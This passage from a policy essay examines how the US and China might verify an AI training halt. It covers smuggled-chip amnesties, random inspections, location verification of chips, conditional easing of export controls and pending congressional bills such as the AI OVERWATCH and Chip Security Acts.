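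An amnesty would therefore work best with harsh penalties for owners who still hid chips after the deadline. The US would have to grant most of the amnesty, since the chips are contraband under American law. A presidential pardon is permanent, but BIS could add a company to the Entity List at any time, so owners might want a written promise that BIS would not use their declarations to list them.

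If people expected an amnesty, they could smuggle more chips before it arrived. Negotiators could limit this by covering only chips that left the factory before the talks became public, which Nvidia should be able to check from the serial numbers. Political opposition would be harder to deal with. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the door "must be slammed shut" on the flow of chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators who agree with him would dislike letting Chinese companies keep the smuggled chips.

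An amnesty would do nothing about chips that the Chinese government itself wanted to hide. But if most private owners came forward, inspectors would have fewer unexplained chips to investigate, and the government would find it harder to claim that a secret site belonged to a company it didn't know about.

### Spot checks and a known error

Random checks are good at testing a declaration. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, an inspector who checks 300 entries at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1 per cent are missing, the same chance requires checking about 3,000. Inspectors would have to choose the entries themselves, give little warning, and be free to open any box, a condition Megaspeed reportedly resisted.

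Random inspections are poor at finding chips that aren't on any list. Suppose China had 5,000 buildings, each with enough electricity for 1,000 chips, and one of them contained a secret cluster. Fifty random inspections a year would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If informants and electricity records narrowed the search to 100 buildings, the same 50 inspections would have a 50 per cent chance.

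Even with good inspections, the accounts would never balance, so the two governments would have to decide in advance how many unexplained chips they could tolerate. Nuclear inspectors do something similar at plants that process plutonium, which always have some "material unaccounted for". They investigate when the amount is too large to be measurement error.

With a tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cheat would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors and spies time to notice. But 10,000 is only 0.05 per cent of 20 million, and Nvidia's figures for a single customer were off by five times as much. A tolerance of 100,000 would be easier to meet, but the cheat would then need only a month.

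The tolerance for unexplained chips should be set as a number rather than a percentage. If each country could leave 1 per cent of its chips unexplained, the United States could hide about 144,000 H100-equivalents, while China, which has far fewer chips, could hide only 20,000. Chinese negotiators would notice that the United States could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in 20 days with its hidden chips, while China would need almost five months.

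Waiting would make any tolerance harder to meet. If chip sales keep growing as fast as Epoch AI has found, the same percentage error will amount to more and more chips, even though the chips smuggled before 2026 will become a smaller share of the world's stock.

### Would fewer controls have left better records?

Chinese companies that can buy chips legally have less reason to smuggle them. Between 2024 and the ban of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Nvidia knows who first bought them. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips during the ban, which lasted from April to July. Demand on the black market seemed to fall when the ban ended, although Epoch AI isn't sure whether it stayed low after Beijing restricted H20 imports. This episode is fairly good evidence that the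 controls turned some recorded sales into unrecorded ones.

A lawful buyer also has reasons to stay in touch with the manufacturer, such as repairs and technical support. If Washington had never restricted the chips, Nvidia might now have a reasonably good list of China's large clusters, and Chinese owners would have less to hide from inspectors. Some owners, particularly the armed forces, would still not have disclosed their clusters, and buyers could still have resold chips without telling anyone. Sales records don't show who uses a chip. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

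But lawful sales would have given China many more chips. The January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If Nvidia sold China a million H200s and 1 per cent went missing, inspectors would have to look for 10,000 chips instead of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates. The other 990,000 would be in known places, and inspectors could watch them for as long as the halt lasted. If the halt collapsed, China could use them to perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

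An American official should therefore prefer more chips with better records to fewer chips with worse ones if they expect a halt to last, and the reverse if they expect it to fail. Ending the controls now would make an amnesty easier by removing the reason the chips were contraband, but it would not recover the missing records. Licensed sales probably leave the best records, because the January 2026 rule requires exporters to identify remote users as well as buyers. Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips under license in the quarter to October 2026, an eighth of the number smugglers had probably already delivered.

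## Could the controls be designed to support a halt?

China can't currently do anything that would make Washington lift the chip controls. BIS attaches conditions to H200 licences, but none of them limits how large a model the buyer may train. To support a halt, Washington would have to ease the controls in return for Chinese steps that inspectors can check, and accept some limits on American companies, with China able to check compliance.

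### Relief in return for verified steps

The US government could publish an offer that names the controls it would ease and what China would have to do in return for each. NATO's offer to cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own had this structure. The US offer should also name the controls that would stay, such as those on sales to China's armed forces, so that Chinese officials don't learn only after making concessions that those controls will remain.

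The table shows one possible sequence, which neither government has proposed.

| Step both countries take | Relief for China | Could Washington take the relief back? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange confidential lists of large data centres | Licences to rent chips abroad for running finished models | Yes, within days |
| Admit each other's inspectors to some of those sites | A quarterly quota of H200s for inspected sites | Only future deliveries |
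| Cap new training runs for a year | Newer chips and memory | Only future deliveries |
| Agree to a lasting halt | Looser limits on servicing chipmaking machines | Partly, by stopping repairs and spare parts |

Renting would be a good place to start because the chips would stay outside China, where an operator can close a customer's account in a day. Chatham House recommends supplementing export controls with measures such as compute thresholds for training, limits on the queries a model will answer and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. With similar checks, operators could let Chinese companies rent chips to serve their customers but not to train new models. But Beijing would value this relief less than chips of its own because Washington could easily withdraw it.

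Delivered chips, by contrast, are hard to take back. An export licence only permits shipment, and BIS can't collect chips from a Chinese data centre. Nvidia could refuse to repair or update them, but smuggled chips already run in China without its help. A remote off switch would make it easier to withdraw delivered chips from use, but it would also confirm Chinese suspicions that American chips are a trap.

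Washington could limit its losses by selling the chips in instalments. If it offered a million H200s over ten quarters, each delivery of 100,000 would add less than 4 per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China already has. If China cheated after the fourth delivery, it would keep 400,000 chips, equal to about 14 per cent of its present stock. Those chips would help it in a renewed race, but China already has enough to break the training limit without them.

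However, the threat to stop deliveries would weaken with each instalment and disappear after the last. Washington could avoid this by offering a continuing supply instead of a fixed total. Today's chips will look slow in a few years, so China would still have something to lose if it expected regular access to newer ones.

China also couldn't take back the locations of its data centres once it had disclosed them to American officials, so the first exchange should probably be small, perhaps covering only a few commercial sites in each country. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay published by China Focus, cites a similar condition from the political scientist William Norris, who argues that economic pressure works only if the demand is small enough for the target to accept, the target needs the goods more than the other side does, and it can't easily buy them elsewhere.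 A list of data centres is a much smaller demand than an end to frontier training.

Conditional relief would tie the existing pressure to a demand about AI. It would damage trust only a little if Washington kept to the published terms, but a great deal if American officials added demands about Taiwan or rare earths halfway through. BIS could start most of the sequence by changing its own rules, unless Congress intervened. For the later steps, it would also want the agreement of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines. The relief in the second row of the table would be worth very little unless Beijing relaxed its own limits on H200 imports.

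### How location verification works

Better location verification could make conditional relief safer by showing whether chips had stayed where the licence required. This means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, through site visits, signed statements from the owner or the chip's response to a signal.

For the last of these, each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with the key and send it back. The server would time the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds could be at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't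 make the signal travel faster.

The method has weaknesses. Someone who extracted a chip's key could send the chip to China and leave a decoy in Malaysia to respond in its place. A chip that is switched off or still in its box doesn't respond at all. Ordinary network delays can also make an honest owner's chip look too far away. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up missing and late responses in person.

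### The Chip Security Act

An early text of the Chip Security Act, published by the US Congress, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring location verification on advanced chips. The current draft is more flexible, and inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip could each satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law on 5 December 2026.

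The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't put this in writing and didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster isn't a neutral witness, but Nvidia is also voluntarily moving towards tracking. On 30 November it said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

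The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems the chips run. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs random numbers gives attackers much less to exploit than one that accepts remote commands, and inspections require no additions to the chip.

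### The dispute over H20 "backdoors"

Chinese officials have already treated location tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

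Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued the following week that they shouldn't have kill switches either. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May, had not passed, so no American law required tracking in the H20.

The summons came about two weeks after Washington had assured Nvidia it could sell the H20 in China again, so it may have been partly meant to steer customers towards Huawei. But the suspicion had some basis. American lawmakers had proposed that chips report their location to satisfy American officials, and a government that depended on such chips would want to know what else they could report.

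### Could a tool for policing China serve both sides?

Under the Chip Security Act, Washington would check American chips abroad, but not American chips at home or chips made by Huawei. A halt would require checks on all of these. Chinese officials would also want to know who ran the servers and held the keys. If Nvidia and BIS did, a Chinese data centre would in effect be reporting to the US government, the one its operators feared most.

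A mutual system would need a design that engineers from both countries had examined, servers under joint control, and no means of switching chips off. Secure devices of this kind may be years away. Until then, signals could track chips in countries such as Malaysia, where diversion is the main worry, while inspectors counted chips by hand in China and the United States.

Even a perfect system would show only a chip's approximate location. A radius of 500 kilometres around Shanghai covers several provinces, and narrowing it to 50 kilometres would require a reply within half a millisecond. Inspectors would still need to visit the building to see whether the chips were training a model. The system also wouldn't find chips that smugglers had already moved, because their owners would have no reason to install it, even if an amnesty gave them a reason to declare the chips.

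Location verification would give Washington more leverage if it made the controls harder to evade, since Chinese companies would then depend more on licensed sales. Imposing it unilaterally would probably reduce trust. The United States could limit that loss of trust by first putting the same checks on some American data centres, which would require the consent of the companies that own them.

### Limits on American companies

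American companies can resume training as quickly as they can stop it, so a limit on them is easier to reverse than a shipment of chips. If they paused for three months and China cheated, the United States would lose at most three months of its four-to-eight-month lead and would still have all its chips. If McGuire is right that even modest limits on American AI would appeal to a China that was far enough behind, Washington could offer such limits in exchange for some Chinese restraint and keep the chips to offer later.

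Beijing has asked for proof that American rules bind American companies, but the current restrictions are weak evidence of this. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in which American officials use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom. MacCarthy writes that China is moving towards a similar system by requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Both policies restrict who can use a finished model, so a company could obey them and still keep training larger models.

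MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, proposes that a neutral body set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese models, against these standards before release. Sites that distribute models would refuse any that hadn't passed. The tests could help define a halt, though they wouldn't amount to one because they come after training. If both countries accepted the same test for loss of control, they could agree to stop training more capable models once a model failed it.

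The China Focus essay also proposes a limit closer to a halt, under which no AI system should improve itself without express human approval. The two countries' AI safety bodies would jointly define what this means. The essay counts only about two dozen frontier developers across both countries, so inspectors would have few companies to visit, but it warns that this number will grow.

A more direct kind of reciprocity would be a published American cap on training that Chinese observers could check. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for checking AI commitments. In that 1988 experiment, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, so that both governments could see whether the instruments worked before relying on them in a treaty. An AI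 version could begin with one data centre in each country. Visiting inspectors would try to work out which jobs were training, and the hosts would then tell them the answers.

Such an experiment would reveal few secrets if the hosts chose a site without sensitive work. It would need only the two governments and one willing company on each side. A binding cap on American training would be harder, because export controls cover only what leaves the country and a domestic limit would probably need a new law. The cap would also need a president who wanted it. It would slow American progress somewhat, and so reduce American leverage, but it would do more than any other design to persuade Beijing that Washington was serious.

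### The deal that Brundage and Werner propose

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Werner argue for an AI deal on different grounds from the supporters of a halt. They accept that export controls have slowed China down, but think the controls only delay China in getting very powerful AI. They therefore argue that Washington should keep competing with Beijing while cooperating on the dangers both countries face.

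Their main addition is a political assurance from Washington to Beijing that the United States doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's authority. The two governments would make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking computing power. Brundage and Werner fear that if the party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety, move against Taiwan or build an enormous data centre. They think China could build one of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States.

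Washington could give the assurance without giving up any chips, which would also make it weak evidence of good intentions. Brundage and Werner suggest backing it up with work that helps everyone, such as fixing security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. This would be worthwhile anyway, but it would do little to show that American companies would stop training, which a Chinese official considering a halt would care about more.

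### Should AI safety be kept apart from trade?

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before advising President Biden, would keep export controls off the agenda of AI talks so that China couldn't use the talks to get technology. McGuire adds that the Americans and Soviets never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for safety work, but is more hopeful about the talks. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two would share some methods for testing dangerous abilities. Sheehan argues that officials wouldn't have to trust each other's promises, because a long technical conversation shows whether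 the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted looser controls, since a government that works on safety as a favour to another will do it badly.

This is a good argument about research and testing, where the quality of the work depends on people who care about it. It applies less well to a cap on computing power, because an inspector can check whether a data centre is training a large model, whatever its owner thinks about AI safety. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that the modest approach might not be enough.

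The events of 2026 also count against a strict separation. The two governments held their AI talks through the trade channel, which gave the subject a higher rank than it had in Geneva, and the dialogue continued despite the remote-access rule. But it is impossible to know how talks in a separate channel would have gone, and the talks so far have covered only measures that required little sacrifice from either side.

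Using the trade channel is risky because a dispute over rare earths when the truce expires in January could also end the AI talks.

It would make sense to divide the subjects by whether they involve chips. An emergency line and exchanges on testing should continue during any trade dispute, and neither requires offering chips as a reward. Negotiations over a halt would be about computing power from the start, so excluding chip controls would be artificial, though the talks could still exclude tariffs and rare earths. McGuire's comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't rule out including chip controls, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb and accept inspections. Beijing would also have to accept this division, and it might refuse to set aside its rare-earth controls while Washington was restricting chip exports to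 China.

### Bills that would fix the controls in law

Congress may soon decide how much a president can offer. The AI OVERWATCH Act has several versions, and their differences matter for a halt.

The US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced in December, would require BIS to send Congress each proposed licence for advanced chips to China 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution, but a president could veto that resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 21 January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

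The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, is stricter. BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the ceiling in the January 2026 rule, and for many weaker ones first marketed after 1 January 2026. The ban would not cover the H200, but before licensing a sale BIS would have to certify that it would not harm the American advantage in installed computing power. BIS could hardly certify this if the sale were meant to give China more chips as part of a halt, since the deal might be intended to narrow that advantage.

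As introduced, both texts would also cancel every existing licence for these chips and block new ones until the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy. A Chinese company with an approved order would lose it without having done anything wrong, which would give China reason to doubt any relief that depends on licences.

The version that went into the Senate's defence bill in July seems milder. It would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months, and its certifications cover American supply, illegal end uses and unauthorised remote access, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their defence bills (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Beijing had objected to the chip measures in July, calling them a threat to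 global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures proposed for the annual defence bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that congressional leaders could publish the package within days. The package would contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, and allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Congress passes a defence bill every year, but Nvidia and the White House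 got a similar chip measure removed from the last one.

If the 18-month ban became law in December 2026, it would last until about the middle of 2028, covering much of the period when China's chip shortage will probably be worst. That would make the threat more believable, because Beijing could no longer hope that Nvidia's lobbyists or a trade negotiator would get it Blackwell chips in the meantime. But the president also couldn't offer those chips in exchange for a halt without going back to Congress. Faisal reports that the bill also covers remote access, so it could restrict the rentals that would be easiest to offer first.

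The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) is a tougher proposal that would leave the president even less discretion. Congress would have to pass a resolution approving each export of advanced AI chips to China, so legislators who opposed a halt could try to hold up every instalment of chips.

Congress could instead write the conditions for relief into the law. It did something like this in 1974 with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration but let the president waive the rule each year. The Soviet Union rejected the terms in January 1975. China received waivers from 1980 but needed a new one every year until it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The amendment still applied to Russia in 2012, long after Russians had become free to emigrate. Chinese officials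 know from experience that an American law can stay in force after the behaviour it was meant to change has ended.

A law designed to support a halt would therefore have to specify when the controls end as well as when they begin. For example, it could suspend certain controls once inspectors confirmed that China had taken a step named in the law, and restore them if inspectors found a violation. If the law also required a new vote in Congress to reimpose the controls for any other reason, a later president would find this relief harder to withdraw than the relief Obama promised Iran. The House text of the AI OVERWATCH Act does not tie relief to any step by China, and it has no clause that would let a president waive the restrictions.
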